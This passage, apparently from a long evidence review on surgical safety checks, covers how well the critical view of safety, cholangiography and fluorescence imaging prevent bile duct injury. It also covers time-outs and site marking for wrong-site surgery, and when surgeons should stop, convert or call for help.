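| 2025 meta-analysis, adjusted | 0.92 (0.70–1.23) | Burns and colleagues |

Reviews disagree about whether to use intraoperative cholangiography routinely or selectively. *Routine versus selective intraoperative cholangiography during cholecystectomy*, a meta-analysis of eight studies with more than two million patients, reports an injury rate of 0.36% with routine use and 0.53% with selective use. It estimates that routine use would prevent seven injuries a year in Sweden, at a cost of about €24,900 for each year of healthy life gained. Kovács, Németh and colleagues (2022) favour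 selective use in their meta-analysis, *Selective intraoperative cholangiography should be considered over routine intraoperative cholangiography during cholecystectomy*. *Post-cholecystectomy Bile Duct Injury in Mexico*, a 2026 review, also favours selective imaging, along with more reliable assessment of the critical view.

Most estimates suggest a benefit, but it shrinks when researchers control more carefully for confounding. A reduction of about 20% seems plausible, and so does no reduction. At a baseline rate of 0.3%, a 20% reduction would prevent one injury in about 1,700 operations. The case for checkpoints is stronger for patients with acute cholecystitis, who have a higher baseline risk and had the clearest benefit in Sweden.

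### Fluorescence imaging

A newer check uses a dye called indocyanine green and needs neither an X-ray nor a cut into a duct. A doctor injects the dye into a vein, and the liver passes it into the bile. The dye glows under near-infrared light, so the surgeon can see the ducts on a screen before starting to dissect and can look again at any time. But with cholangiography, the surgeon has to choose a duct before getting any picture.

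In *Comparative Evaluation of Standard Cholangiography, Intravenous, and Intracholecystic Indocyanine Green Fluorescence Cholangiography*, Symeonidis, Mantzoros and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 patients in Greece to an ordinary cholangiogram, indocyanine green dye injected into a vein six hours before surgery, or the same dye injected directly into the gallbladder. The surgeons saw the main ducts about equally often with each method, but both fluorescence methods were faster and surgeons preferred them. All the patients were having planned surgery, and three experienced surgeons did all the operations, so the results may not apply to harder cases.

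The trial's 240 patients were too few to measure an effect on injuries, and larger collections of trials have not found one. Symeonidis and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of eight trials with 1,586 patients in which fluorescence helped surgeons find the common bile duct but made no significant difference to injuries. They also cite a trial of 134 patients with acute cholecystitis in which fluorescence gave surgeons no better a view than an X-ray and did not help them reach the critical view sooner.

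Brunt and colleagues describe a trial of 639 patients that compared fluorescence with ordinary white light. Before dissection, surgeons using fluorescence had 2.3 to 3.6 times the odds of detecting each of seven structures. There were two mild injuries, both in the white-light group, but that difference could easily be chance. Moderate or severe inflammation reduced detection by about 40 to 70%, and those are the cases where surgeons most need the method.

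A surgeon could also see a brightly glowing common bile duct and still mistake it for the cystic duct.

### Have injury rates fallen?

Surgeons have had the critical view since 1995, so a large effect might appear in national figures. Mantke and colleagues cite an analysis of 307,788 operations in which injuries fell from 0.69% in 1994–1999 to 0.22% in 2010–2014. In England, El-Dhuwaib and colleagues found a slight downward trend in reconstructions, from 0.09% of operations in 2001–2002 to 0.06% in 2012–2013, with a peak of 0.13% in between.

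Other figures are flat or rising. Waage and Nilsson found that Sweden's injury rate was 0.40% in 1987–1990, 0.32% in 1991–1995 and 0.47% in 1996–2001. In *Major iatrogenic bile duct injury during elective cholecystectomy* (2023), Klos, Gregořík and colleagues cite a large US study in which injuries requiring surgery levelled off at 0.23% despite growing experience with laparoscopy. Sgaramella and colleagues write that injuries have not decreased in countries where the critical view is mandatory.

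Record-keeping can distort injury rates. Klos and colleagues counted 186 major injuries in 76,345 planned operations in the Czech Republic between 2018 and 2021, a rate of 0.24%. In the register, the rate was 0.06% for laparoscopic surgery and 1.28% for open surgery. But the register did not record conversions, so an operation that began laparoscopically and became open after an injury counted as open. The team thinks the true laparoscopic rate could be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.6%.

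Even a reliable fall in bile duct injuries would be hard to credit to the critical view alone, because during the same years surgeons gained experience with laparoscopy, trainees began to learn it under supervision, and cameras improved. Injury rates that stayed flat are ambiguous too, since many surgeons who say they use the critical view do not achieve it. National trends can show whether the overall effort to reduce injuries has worked, but not whether the check works when a surgeon does it properly.

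### What the guideline recommends

Brunt and colleagues wrote their guideline for five American, European and international surgical societies. Their working group reviewed the evidence on 18 questions, and 25 experts voted on its proposals in October 2018. Each recommendation has one grade for its strength and another for the certainty of the evidence.

| Situation | Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
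| Any laparoscopic gallbladder removal | Use the critical view | Expert opinion |
| Acute cholecystitis, now or in the past | Use cholangiography liberally | Conditional, very low certainty |
| Unclear anatomy or a suspected injury | Image the ducts, in particular by cholangiography | Strong, very low certainty |
| Planned surgery without acute cholecystitis | None on cholangiography | Inconclusive evidence |
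| Fluorescence in addition to white light | May be considered | Conditional, very low certainty |
| Fluorescence compared with cholangiography | None | Insufficient evidence |

The panel found no study that directly compared the critical view with other ways of identifying the ducts. It recommended the view because the reasoning behind it is sound, surgeons can achieve it in most patients, and there was almost no evidence that reasonable attempts cause harm. Its strong recommendation for imaging rests on evidence of very low certainty, which would normally justify only a conditional recommendation. The panel made an exception because an unnoticed injury can be fatal.

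The experts agreed on every question except whether surgeons should document the critical view with photographs or video. Surgeons at the meeting worried about lawsuits. Photographs and video would let someone else check a surgeon's claim to have achieved the view, and the panel thought that better documentation might encourage more surgeons to use it.

A later guideline from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) and its partner society for liver, pancreas and bile duct surgery covers research through 2024, but it addresses how and when to repair an injury, not how to prevent one. *Navigating the Impossible Gallbladder*, a 2026 review, still relies on the earlier SAGES advice for prevention.

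The guideline strongly recommends imaging when the surgeon is unsure of the anatomy or suspects an injury, but surgeons who cut the common bile duct by mistake have usually had no doubts or suspicions. The advice on acute cholecystitis avoids this problem because it depends on the patient's condition, not the surgeon's confidence. Still, some patients in Hugh's series were injured in operations that seemed easy. If such a patient has no history of acute cholecystitis and the surgeon has no doubts, the guideline's imaging advice doesn't call for an X-ray.

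## Do time-outs and site marking prevent wrong-site surgery?

A surgeon removing a gallbladder usually has to work out where the cystic duct runs during the operation. Before a knee replacement, the consent form, clinic notes and X-rays should already agree on which knee to replace, so someone can catch a plan to operate on the wrong one by comparing it with those records and asking the patient. US hospitals have had to make such checks since 2004. There are good reasons to make them, but the evidence that they have made wrong-site surgery rarer is weak.

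The term "wrong-site surgery" usually also covers the wrong patient, the wrong procedure and the wrong level of the spine. *Assessment of Incorrect Surgical Procedures Within and Outside the Operating Room* (Neily, Soncrant and colleagues, 2018) counted 277 such events in US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) hospitals between 2010 and 2017. Staff treated the wrong side in 90 cases, some other wrong site in 65, the wrong spinal level in 16 and the wrong patient in two. They performed the wrong procedure in 14. Another 86 cases involved a wrong or expired implant, usually an artificial lens for the eye.

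The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a bulletin from the state's safety agency, describes a woman who went to an outpatient surgery centre instead of the oral surgery practice next door. The staff worked out who she was only after she remarked in the recovery room, "All this to have a tooth out." They then sent her to the oral surgery practice.

### The Universal Protocol

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, introduced its three-part Universal Protocol in July 2004. *The Universal Protocol* (O'Leary, 2004), by the commission's then president, reports that more than 50 professional organisations endorsed it. The current wording is in the commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. Stanton (2025) reports that the new chapter added no requirements.

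In the verification step before the procedure, staff confirm the patient, the procedure and the site, with the patient's help if possible. They use a standard list to check that the consent form, labelled scans and any implants are at hand. According to Relias Media's *Mark the site and take time out before surgery begins*, the original version said these documents had to match each other, the patient's expectations and the team's understanding. Staff had to resolve any discrepancy before starting.

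When a procedure could be done at more than one site, the person accountable for it marks the correct site on the skin. The mark must still be visible after staff clean the skin and drape the patient. Hospitals need another method where a mark is impractical, as on teeth. PSNet's *Wrong-Site, Wrong-Procedure, and Wrong-Patient Surgery* (2019) reports that when British hospitals adopted marking, some staff were unsure whether a mark meant "operate here" or "avoid this". The Joint Commission now requires each hospital to use one unambiguous type of mark.

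In a time-out, a designated person calls a pause immediately before the first cut, and the surgeon, anaesthesia staff, nurse and technician have to agree on the patient's identity, the site and the procedure. The pause before clipping a duct is similar, except that the surgeon has to judge the anatomy, whereas the team in a time-out can look up the answer.

Together, the three parts carry information from the records to the operating table. A patient who is awake can object to a mark on the wrong knee, and the mark is still there once the patient is asleep. But if the surgeon marks the wrong knee because of a mistaken record and the patient doesn't notice, the mark will make that knee look verified.

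### Did the errors become rarer?

Kwaan, Studdert and Zinner (2006), in *Incidence, patterns, and prevention of wrong-site surgery*, studied nearly three million operations between 1985 and 2004, almost all of them before the protocol, and found a rate of one wrong-site operation in 112,994. Hempel, Maggard-Gibbons and Nguyen (2015), in *Wrong-Site Surgery, Retained Surgical Items, and Surgical Fires*, reviewed studies from after 2004 and found a median rate of about one in 100,000.

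These rates are almost the same, but that doesn't show that the protocol failed. Kwaan and colleagues relied on reports to a malpractice insurer, so they would have missed any unreported errors. The later studies used various sources, and their estimates ranged from zero to 3.9 per 10,000. Hospitals may also have become more willing to report errors, which would hide a real improvement.

The VHA's rate of reported events depends heavily on what hospitals count. Reported events in the operating room rose from 0.4 per 10,000 procedures in 2006–2009 to 0.53 in 2010–2017. But in 2010 the VHA introduced a system that clearly required hospitals to report expired implants, and expired lenses account for 52 of the later events. The Joint Commission doesn't count these as wrong-site surgery. Without any implant cases, the later rate would be about 0.29 per 10,000, or one in 35,000, which is still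 about three times Kwaan and colleagues' rate.

The rate of events that VHA hospitals rated most serious fell from 1.74 to 0.47 per 100,000 procedures between 2000 and 2017. This is the most encouraging long-term figure, since hospitals are less likely to overlook a serious error than a minor one. However, each hospital rated the severity of its own events, and the VHA made many other changes during that period, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the protocol.

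*Incidence of neurosurgical wrong-site surgery before and after implementation* (2013) reports that a neurosurgery department in Peoria, Illinois, had 12 wrong-site operations before the protocol and three after it, a statistically significant fall. But in *Interventions for reducing wrong-site surgery and invasive clinical procedures* (2015), Algie, Mahar and colleagues examined the yearly rates in a neurosurgical study of this kind and found that they had dropped steeply, almost to zero, before the protocol was introduced in 2004. Comparing total cases before and after that year therefore attributes to the protocol a decline that had already begun. Their review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, included only one other study, on wrong tooth extractions, and they concluded that the effect remained unclear.

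A randomised trial is even less realistic for wrong-site surgery than for bile duct injury. Researchers would need about 4.7 million patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from one in 100,000 to one in 200,000.

Malpractice payments give another rough indication. Bettis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events*, found that US payment reports involving the wrong body part fell by an average of 3.6% a year between 2004 and 2025, and also fell slightly as a share of all physicians' malpractice reports. They warn against treating payments as a measure of how often the errors happen. A payment depends on a successful claim, and the report typically comes three years after the event.

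### The latest counts

| Where and when | Events | What the count includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 127 | Voluntary reports of wrong site, patient, procedure or implant | Joint Commission |
| England, April 2025 to March 2026 (provisional) | 166 | Wrong-site surgery, including 17 procedures meant for another patient | NHS England |
| Pennsylvania, 2015–2024 | 664 | Mandatory reports of wrong side, site, patient or procedure | Taylor and colleagues |

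The US total is from the Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025). It was 13% higher than in 2023, but the review warns against inferring a trend from voluntary reports. Those reports certainly miss many events. Taylor, Quesenberry and Yonash (2026), in *Wrong-Site Surgery*, found about 66 events a year in Pennsylvania, which has roughly 4% of the US population. At the same rate, the whole country would have around 1,700 a year.

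Pennsylvania's mandatory reports show no obvious improvement since the protocol began. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory counted 717 wrong-site events in operating rooms from July 2004 to September 2016, and the average was still about one a week. There is no comparable count from before 2004.

Future comparisons will be difficult too. NHS England now accepts reports of these events through a newer national system, which may change how many it receives. In the United States, the Joint Commission is adopting a shared list of serious events, which changes how hospitals define and review them (Jacobs, 2026).

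### What the WHO checklist studies add

The World Health Organization (WHO) built a time-out into a longer surgical checklist. Teams complete some of its 19 items before anaesthesia, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity and the surgical site, and also check allergies, antibiotics, expected blood loss and sponge counts.

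Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, in both rich and poor countries, and published the results in 2009 as *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*. They compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

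Ontario then required its hospitals to use a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption and the three months after, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are consistent with a reduction of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving in the eight hospitals.

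One explanation is that the eight hospitals had chosen to take part and had help training their staff, whereas Ontario's were complying with an order. Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations, but the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape argued in an editorial that many teams probably weren't really using it. Ontario also started with a lower death rate, which left less to improve. Neither study had a control group, so some of the 2009 improvement may have come from other changes or from staff knowing researchers were watching.

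Both studies measured much more than wrong-site surgery. At a rate of one case in 100,000, we would expect about two wrong-site operations among all the Ontario patients and probably none in the eight hospitals. A checklist could therefore save many lives through antibiotics and better preparation without anyone being able to tell whether it prevented any wrong-site operations. PSNet accepts that checklists improve surgical safety in general, but also notes that an effect on such rare errors is hard to show.

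### Counting vertebrae

The records may correctly list the diseased vertebra, but the surgeon still has to find it among several that look similar. A mark on the skin shows only the general area. *Unusual spine anatomy contributing to wrong level spine surgery* reports that surgeons can't reliably identify the level by sight and touch, so they need an X-ray during the operation.

*Anatomical Variations That Can Lead to Spine Surgery at the Wrong Level* describes one common method of checking the spinal level. The surgeon places a needle between the bony ridges at the back of two vertebrae and takes an X-ray from the side. The surgeon then counts from a landmark, such as the sacrum at the base of the spine, to see which level the needle has reached. Some teams then hold a second time-out so that everyone can confirm the level on the image before the surgeon continues.

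A surgeon can see exactly where the needle is on the X-ray and still number the vertebrae incorrectly. Most people have five lumbar vertebrae, in the lower back, but some have six. Suppose a radiologist counts down from the ribs and reports a damaged disc between the fourth and fifth. The surgeon counts up from the sacrum, assumes the lowest vertebra is the fifth, and operates one disc too low. Everyone at the time-out can agree on "L4–L5" because that label is on the consent form, even though the surgeon is using it for a different disc.

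Counting is even harder in the chest, where the shoulders cast shadows on the image. The surgeon may need several overlapping X-rays to count up to the right vertebra and can lose track between them. *The utility of preoperative computed tomography-guided screw marking in thoracic spine surgery* adds that many growths inside the spinal canal leave the bone unchanged, so the X-ray shows no sign of disease that could confirm the count.

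In *Early vs. Late Unplanned Returns to the Operating Room (URTOR) in Neurosurgery*, three of the four patients who had surgery at the wrong level had severely curved spines. Their surgeons said they had seemed to reach a different vertebra when counting from the front than from the side. The VHA already requires surgeons to confirm the marker on an X-ray, and by 2018 it was planning to recommend bringing in a radiologist whenever anyone on the team questioned the marker's position.

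*Minimal Invasive Pre-Op CT-Guided Gold-Fiducials in Local Anesthesia for Easy Level Localization* cites an anonymous survey in which 68% of spine surgeons said they had operated at the wrong level at least once. Surgeons don't routinely take images after surgery, so some cases probably go unnoticed. The Universal Protocol may not have helped much. Becker's ASC's *Wrong Site Surgery Rates Similar Before and After Universal Protocol Implementation* describes research that called for additional precautions in spine surgery.

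A more direct solution is to mark the vertebra itself. Before the operation, a doctor uses a CT scan to place a small screw or gold marker in or beside the diseased vertebra. During surgery, the surgeon looks for the marker on the X-ray instead of relying on a count of the vertebrae. The doctor placing the marker could still choose the wrong vertebra, but makes that choice using a detailed scan and before the patient has been cut open.

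### Why teams confirm the wrong thing

Kwaan and colleagues judged that the Universal Protocol might have prevented only 62% of the cases they reviewed. One reason is that an error can enter the records long before the operation. Physician's Weekly cites estimates that 20 to 30% of wrong-site and wrong-patient procedures begin before the patient is admitted, for example when a doctor dictates the wrong side into a clinic note or someone mislabels an X-ray. If a secretary copies the side from that note to the booking form and a nurse copies it to the consent form, all three documents will list the same side, but the copies add no evidence that it is correct. Checking the original scan might provide some evidence, as might asking the patient "Which knee hurts?" instead of "It's the left knee, isn't it?"

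Following a protocol does not guarantee that surgeons will operate on the correct site. The Hospitalist describes a Minnesota hospital where surgeons removed the wrong kidney, although the hospital said it had been following the state hospital association's protocol. *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"* cites 427 reports from Pennsylvania, of which 56% were near misses. In 31 of the other 190 or so, the error happened despite a formal time-out.

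Teams also recite the time-out without checking anything. Problems with the time-out were the most common root cause in the VHA study, accounting for 28% of the 507 causes hospitals identified. Some investigators wrote that the team had done the time-out but not "mindfully". Neily and colleagues find this hopeful because hospitals were at least judging how well teams did the time-out, not just whether they did it.

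Attention fades because errors are rare. At a rate of one in 100,000, a nurse who takes part in 1,000 operations a year would see one wrong-site operation every 100 years on average. Near misses are more common, but staff still find nothing wrong in almost every time-out. Radiologists missed a larger share of cancers when cancer was rare, and staff who expect the answer to be "yes" may similarly stop looking at the wristband.

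Even someone who notices a discrepancy has to interrupt the surgeon in front of everyone. The protocol requires the team to agree, but a nurse who has doubts and stays quiet looks the same as one who agrees. Hospitals that analysed wrong surgeries for the Joint Commission in 2024 often cited a lack of shared understanding within the team, and they cited a missing or incomplete time-out about as often.

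Silence is less likely to be mistaken for agreement when team members read information aloud instead of answering yes or no. For instance, the nurse could read the side from the consent form before the surgeon names it. The VHA planned a similar rule for eye surgery, requiring staff to state a lens's expiry date and have it read back at the time-out and again just before the surgeon implanted the lens.

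## When do surgeons stop, change the operation or call for help?

A failed check protects the patient only if the surgeon then does something different, such as taking an X-ray, leaving part of the gallbladder behind or calling a colleague. Surgeons often rely on their own unease to decide when to do this, but a surgeon who has mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct may feel none. Surgical societies therefore recommend stopping rules based on what the surgeon can see, although the alternatives to carrying on can also harm the patient.

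### Slowing down and drifting

In *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, Moulton and Regehr (2010) studied how experts shift from routine work to deliberate effort. Their team interviewed 28 surgeons from several specialties and watched five liver, pancreas and bile duct surgeons for 147 hours across 29 operations. The operations averaged about five hours, so most were probably much bigger than a gallbladder removal.

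"Slowing down" took four forms, which Patient Safety Solutions' *Slowing Down in the OR* (2010) describes in more detail. Some surgeons stopped altogether, perhaps to recheck the patient's scans or ask a colleague. Some told people in the room to remove a distraction, and others dropped out of a conversation to concentrate. In the mildest form, fine-tuning, the surgeon kept operating while attending to a minor event. The surgeon's hands did not necessarily move more slowly.

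In *'Slowing down When You Should'* (2010), Moulton, Regehr and colleagues asked what set off these moments. Surgeons planned some of them before the operation, because a step is always risky (tying the blood vessels at the top of the thyroid gland, for example) or because a scan had shown something abnormal. Others were responses to a surprise, such as a tumour stuck to surrounding tissue. The pause before clipping the cystic duct is planned, so it doesn't depend on the surgeon noticing anything odd.

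Moulton and Regehr call it "drifting" when a surgeon stays in the automatic mode even though the situation calls for more effort. Drifting led to errors and near misses. Leung and Moulton (2010) give preliminary reasons for it, based on further interviews, in *Contextualizing the Use of Heuristics and Biases*. Time pressure, distraction and fatigue encourage mental shortcuts, while ego and overconfidence may lead a surgeon to look for information that explains away an anomaly.

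Drifting probably accounts for only some misidentifications. A surgeon can concentrate hard on the wrong duct, and the clean dissections on Way and colleagues' tapes don't look like the work of inattentive surgeons. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, a 2026 study of chess experts, found that they switched easily between intuition and deliberation, and suggests that the same applies to surgery. But more deliberation helps less when a surgeon has already misidentified a duct, a problem chess players don't have because they can always see which piece is which.

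The interviews also can't show that slowing down prevents injuries, because the researchers chose surgeons with a reputation for good judgement and did not compare them with others.

A later study tested whether experts slow down at the same moments. St-Martin (2014), in *Exploring a New Methodological Approach for Capturing the 'Slowing Down' Moments*, showed edited videos of six gallbladder removals to ten surgeons who had each done more than 250 of these operations. The surgeons thought aloud as if watching in the operating room. They agreed on some "moments of concern", but the main finding was how much they differed.

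*Towards an Assessment Tool for Surgical Judgement*, by Moulton, Regehr and colleagues, summarises this work and a similar exercise with scans of pancreatic cancer. Experts largely recognised the same cues but disagreed about what they implied. For instance, two surgeons might both notice scarred tissue over the ducts, but only one might think it a reason to stop. Watching a video is easier than operating, and none of the ten experts was responsible for a patient. Still, the results suggest that whether an operation stops depends partly on the surgeon.

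### Stopping rules

With a stopping rule, surgeons decide in advance how to respond to a cue. Abdallah and colleagues describe a three-step plan published in 2019 by Strasberg, who helped to devise the critical view of safety. First, the surgeon tries to identify the duct and artery securely. Second, if conditions make that too dangerous, the operation has reached what Strasberg calls the inflection point, and the surgeon gives up on removing the whole gallbladder laparoscopically. Third, the surgeon finishes by a safer method.

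The main signal to stop, change the operation or call for help is failure to reach the critical view, however sure the surgeon feels about the anatomy. Singh and Brunt treat difficulty reaching it as reason enough to change course, because the dissection itself can injure a duct. *Injuries during Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* puts the point of no return at the moment the surgeon cuts the cystic duct or artery, or at any severe complication before that.

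*Navigating the Impossible Gallbladder* lists more specific signals, such as dense adhesions, severe inflammation and a large stone jammed in the gallbladder's neck. It also advises surgeons to be suspicious if a clip will not close the duct, and to check, ideally by X-ray, before assuming that two visible ducts are a "double cystic duct". Two surgeons in Hugh's series had made that assumption.

Abdallah and colleagues recommend four time-outs: on entering the abdomen, before dissecting the hepatocystic triangle, whenever the anatomy is uncertain, and before clipping. The third happens only if the surgeon has doubts, while the others happen in every operation. At each time-out, the camera operator pulls back for a wide view and the surgeon finds fixed landmarks. One is Rouvière's sulcus, a groove under the liver visible in about 82% of people. A line from this groove across the liver marks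 the lower limit of safe dissection. In Way and colleagues' tapes of operations in which ducts were severed, the surgeons had started dissecting too low, and they might have noticed this if they had checked the line.

There is little direct evidence that such rules reduce injuries. Singh and Brunt describe a study of 173 operations before and after a hospital adopted a six-step programme that included obtaining the critical view, pausing, stopping in dangerous conditions and getting help. Surgeons obtained the view in 95% of operations, up from 57%, and complications during surgery fell from 5.7% to none. But the percentages imply only about four complications in the first period, and the conversion rate didn't change.

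The rules also don't specify how long a surgeon should keep trying. Abdallah and colleagues say that a long operation is no reason to convert if the dissection is progressing safely, so the surgeon has to judge what counts as safe progress.

### What surgeons can do instead

The table draws on Abdallah and colleagues, Singh and Brunt, and *Navigating the Impossible Gallbladder*.

| Option | What speaks for it | Harms and limits |
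|---|---|---|
| X-ray of the ducts | Can reveal a misidentification before the surgeon cuts right through | Needs a tube in a duct or the gallbladder; surgeons can misread it |
| Ultrasound inside the abdomen | No radiation and no cut into a duct | Depends on the operator's skill; shows deep ducts less well |
| Second surgeon | Fresh view, extra hands, support for stopping | May not be available; may share the mistake |
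| Partial removal | Avoids dissecting near the main ducts | Bile leaks, stones left behind |
| Top-down dissection | Starts away from the inflamed triangle | Can lead into major vessels and ducts |
| Drainage | Quick, and relieves the infection | The gallbladder stays in, so the patient usually needs another operation |
| Open conversion | Better exposure and control of bleeding; allows touch | Bigger wound, longer stay, and the anatomy is just as difficult |
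| Referral | Access to a specialist | Delay and a second operation |

An X-ray may be hardest to get when the surgeon most needs it. Abdallah and colleagues cite a study in which surgeons couldn't take one in 15% of patients and got an incomplete or unclear picture in 11%. Three patients had duct injuries, and the X-rays revealed none of these injuries.

In a **partial removal**, the surgeon cuts away most of the gallbladder but leaves about 2 to 3 cm of its neck, which keeps the instruments away from the main ducts. The surgeon can leave this remnant open (the "fenestrating" method) or close it (the "reconstituting" method). Singh and Brunt describe a Dutch study of 191 patients in which bile leaked after 18% of fenestrating operations and 7% of reconstituting ones. Over about six years, symptoms returned in 9% of patients after the fenestrating method and 18% after the reconstituting method.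 There was one bile duct injury among the 191 patients.

The 2026 paper *Suture Versus Non-Suture Closure of the Cystic Duct Orifice* cites a pooled analysis of partial gallbladder removals. Bile leaked in 13.5% of patients, 6.1% had stones left behind, 6.3% needed another operation and 0.8% died. An older pooled analysis found more leaks (18.0%) but fewer reoperations (1.8%), though studies define leaks differently and their patients are not equally ill. *Cholecystectomy in the Context of Cirrhosis, Sclero-Atrophic Cholecystitis, and Gangrenous Cholecystitis* puts the rate of leftover stones at 4 to 15% and notes that doctors often discover them months or years later.

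These complication rates are high for a procedure meant to be safe. But doctors can usually treat a leak with a drain or an endoscope, whereas a severed main duct needs reconstruction.

Abdallah and colleagues cite two 2022 meta-analyses in which top-down dissection led to fewer duct injuries and fewer conversions. *Navigating the Impossible Gallbladder* cites a Swedish series of 1,745 operations with injury rates of 0.07% for top-down dissection and 0.9% for the usual approach, though these rates amount to only a handful of injuries. Top-down dissection is dangerous when scarring has shrunk the gallbladder and fused it to the fibrous plate behind it. A surgeon who follows the wrong side of that plate downwards reaches the main vessels and duct of the liver's right half. *When Critical View of Safety Fails* (Alius, Serban and colleagues, 2023) adds that patients bleed more because the surgeon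 clips the cystic artery only at the end.

Abdallah and colleagues describe one surgeon's practice over 19 years, in which 40 of 757 attempted gallbladder removals could not be completed. In those cases the team drained the gallbladder with a needle, injected antibiotics and stopped. A later laparoscopic removal succeeded in 29 of the 40, and the paper reports no complications from the drainage. But drainage isn't always the cautious choice. In a randomised trial of high-risk patients with acute cholecystitis, cited in *Navigating the Impossible Gallbladder*, patients who had laparoscopic removal did better than those who had a drain placed through the skin.

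A surgeon who can't proceed safely may close the patient and send them to a specialist centre. The case for referral is strongest once a duct has been injured. Abdallah and colleagues cite a review of 88 patients in which specialists succeeded in 94% of their repairs and non-specialists in 17%. The two groups may not have treated equally bad injuries, but the gap is wide. Abdallah and colleagues advise surgeons without specialist help to place a drain, leave the duct alone and transfer the patient.

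### Why converted operations go worse

*Surgical management of acute cholecystitis* (Navez, Ungureanu and colleagues, 2012) gives reason to doubt surgeons' traditional view that conversion to open surgery is the safe fallback. Over two years, 53 Belgian surgeons anonymously reported all 1,089 of their operations for acute cholecystitis. They began 1,015 laparoscopically and converted 116 of these to open surgery.

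| | Completed laparoscopically (899) | Converted (116) |
|---|---|---|
| Bile duct injuries | 4 | 7 |
| Other bile leaks | 13 | 9 |
| All biliary complications | 1.9% | 13.8% |
| Gangrenous gallbladder | 25% | 44% |

Singh and Brunt describe the seven injuries in the converted group as major, but most of the injuries in the laparoscopic operations, converted or not, were partial. Four of the seven happened before conversion, so the conversion can't have caused them. The surgeon suspected the damage and confirmed it after opening the abdomen. The other three happened after conversion. That is 2.6% of the converted patients, against 0.4% of those whose surgeons finished laparoscopically.

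Even this sixfold difference doesn't show that converting is dangerous, because the converted patients largely had difficult gallbladders. Surgeons gave unclear anatomy or technical difficulty as the reason for 58% of conversions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of injury is 0.3% for easy gallbladders and 5% for hard ones, and that opening the abdomen halves the risk in hard ones. If surgeons convert all the hard cases and no others, converted patients will still be injured about eight times as often as the rest. To learn whether conversion helps, researchers would have to compare it with carrying on, or with another bailout, in equally difficult cases.

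Comparisons with partial removal come somewhat closer. In *Bailout for the Difficult Gallbladder*, a 2024 study, surgeons injured a duct in one of 42 laparoscopic partial removals (2.4%) and five of 29 open total removals (17.2%). *Subtotal laparoscopic cholecystectomy versus conversion to open as a bailout procedure*, a larger study from the same year, also found more duct injuries with conversion, but no significant difference in major complications or deaths. It excluded conversions made because something had gone wrong, which removes one source of bias. In both studies the surgeon chose the method, so the worst cases may still have ended up in the open group.

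Converting to open surgery gives the surgeon a different route to the same inflamed tissue. The next important decision is whether to remove the whole gallbladder or only part of it, and many younger surgeons have done few open operations of either kind. The Belgian surgeons did a partial removal in only 2.7% of all their patients.

### Calling a colleague

Abdallah and colleagues write that a second surgeon can prevent misidentification injuries "in up to 18% of cases". *Navigating the Impossible Gallbladder* gives nearly the same number, but as a share of difficult operations. That can't be right as stated, because injuries would have to be far more common than the 1.2% in the Belgian series, where every patient had acute cholecystitis, for a colleague to prevent one in almost a fifth of difficult operations. Preventing up to 18% of injuries is more believable, but neither review explains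 how the figure was measured.

Singh and Brunt think surgeons ask for help too rarely. Both of the other reviews state that asking is not a sign of weakness or incompetence, which suggests that many surgeons fear it looks like one. Singh and Brunt also describe a survey of 56 surgeons in one US health system. Of those who had caused a bile duct injury, 40% had considered converting to open surgery during the operation but trusted their laparoscopic skills and carried on. These surgeons knew the outcome when they answered, and most of the injuries in that system were leaks from the cystic duct. Still, the answers suggest that surgeons often have doubts but carry on because they are confident in their skills.

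*Injuries during Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* recommends calling in a more expert surgeon who has not been involved from the beginning. Researchers don't seem to have tested in the operating room whether that person should hear the first surgeon's conclusion. The cholangiogram and mammogram studies give a reason to withhold it at first, since people who expect a normal image miss more abnormalities. The first surgeon can ask an open question, such as "Which duct is this?", just as staff can ask a patient which knee hurts.

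The colleague needs some facts, such as what the surgeon has already cut and whether an X-ray looked odd. The surgeon can give these facts without saying which duct they think it is, and share that opinion after the colleague has given theirs.

Even a colleague who hasn't heard the first surgeon's opinion may repeat the mistake, because the first surgeon's dissection and traction have made the wrong duct look like the correct one. The second opinion would be more independent if the surgeon first released the traction and pulled the camera back to show the fixed landmarks.

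### Doubt or a visible condition as the trigger

Telling surgeons to stop if they are unsure doesn't help when a surgeon has confidently identified the wrong duct. The think-aloud study suggests that it also gives different results with different surgeons. A requirement that all three conditions be visible before cutting applies to surgeons however confident they are. The rise in bailouts after the Strasbourg hospital introduced its five-second pause may be an example of such a requirement changing what surgeons did.

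Someone still has to judge whether the visible condition is met, and surgeons often report a critical view of safety that reviewers can't find on video. The rule works better if a second person can contradict the surgeon, or if others will check the surgeon's judgment against a photograph.

The other weakness is false alarms. In the Tel Aviv audit the view was missing in 26% of operations, while major injuries occur in perhaps 0.3%. If surgeons responded to every missing view with a partial removal, they would perform about 260 in every 1,000 operations. At the pooled leak rate of 13.5%, about 35 of those patients would leak bile, while at most three major injuries would be prevented. The number of leaks would probably be lower, since many of these gallbladders would be less diseased than those in the pooled studies, but the trade-off would still be poor.

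A surgeon who doesn't have the view should therefore not make the cut, but doesn't automatically have to abandon the planned operation. Singh and Brunt report that in many of the incomplete cases Nijssen and colleagues reviewed, the surgeon could have reached the view just by freeing the lower third of the gallbladder. The surgeon can keep dissecting and check again if the tissue allows it, or otherwise take an X-ray, call for help or choose a bailout.

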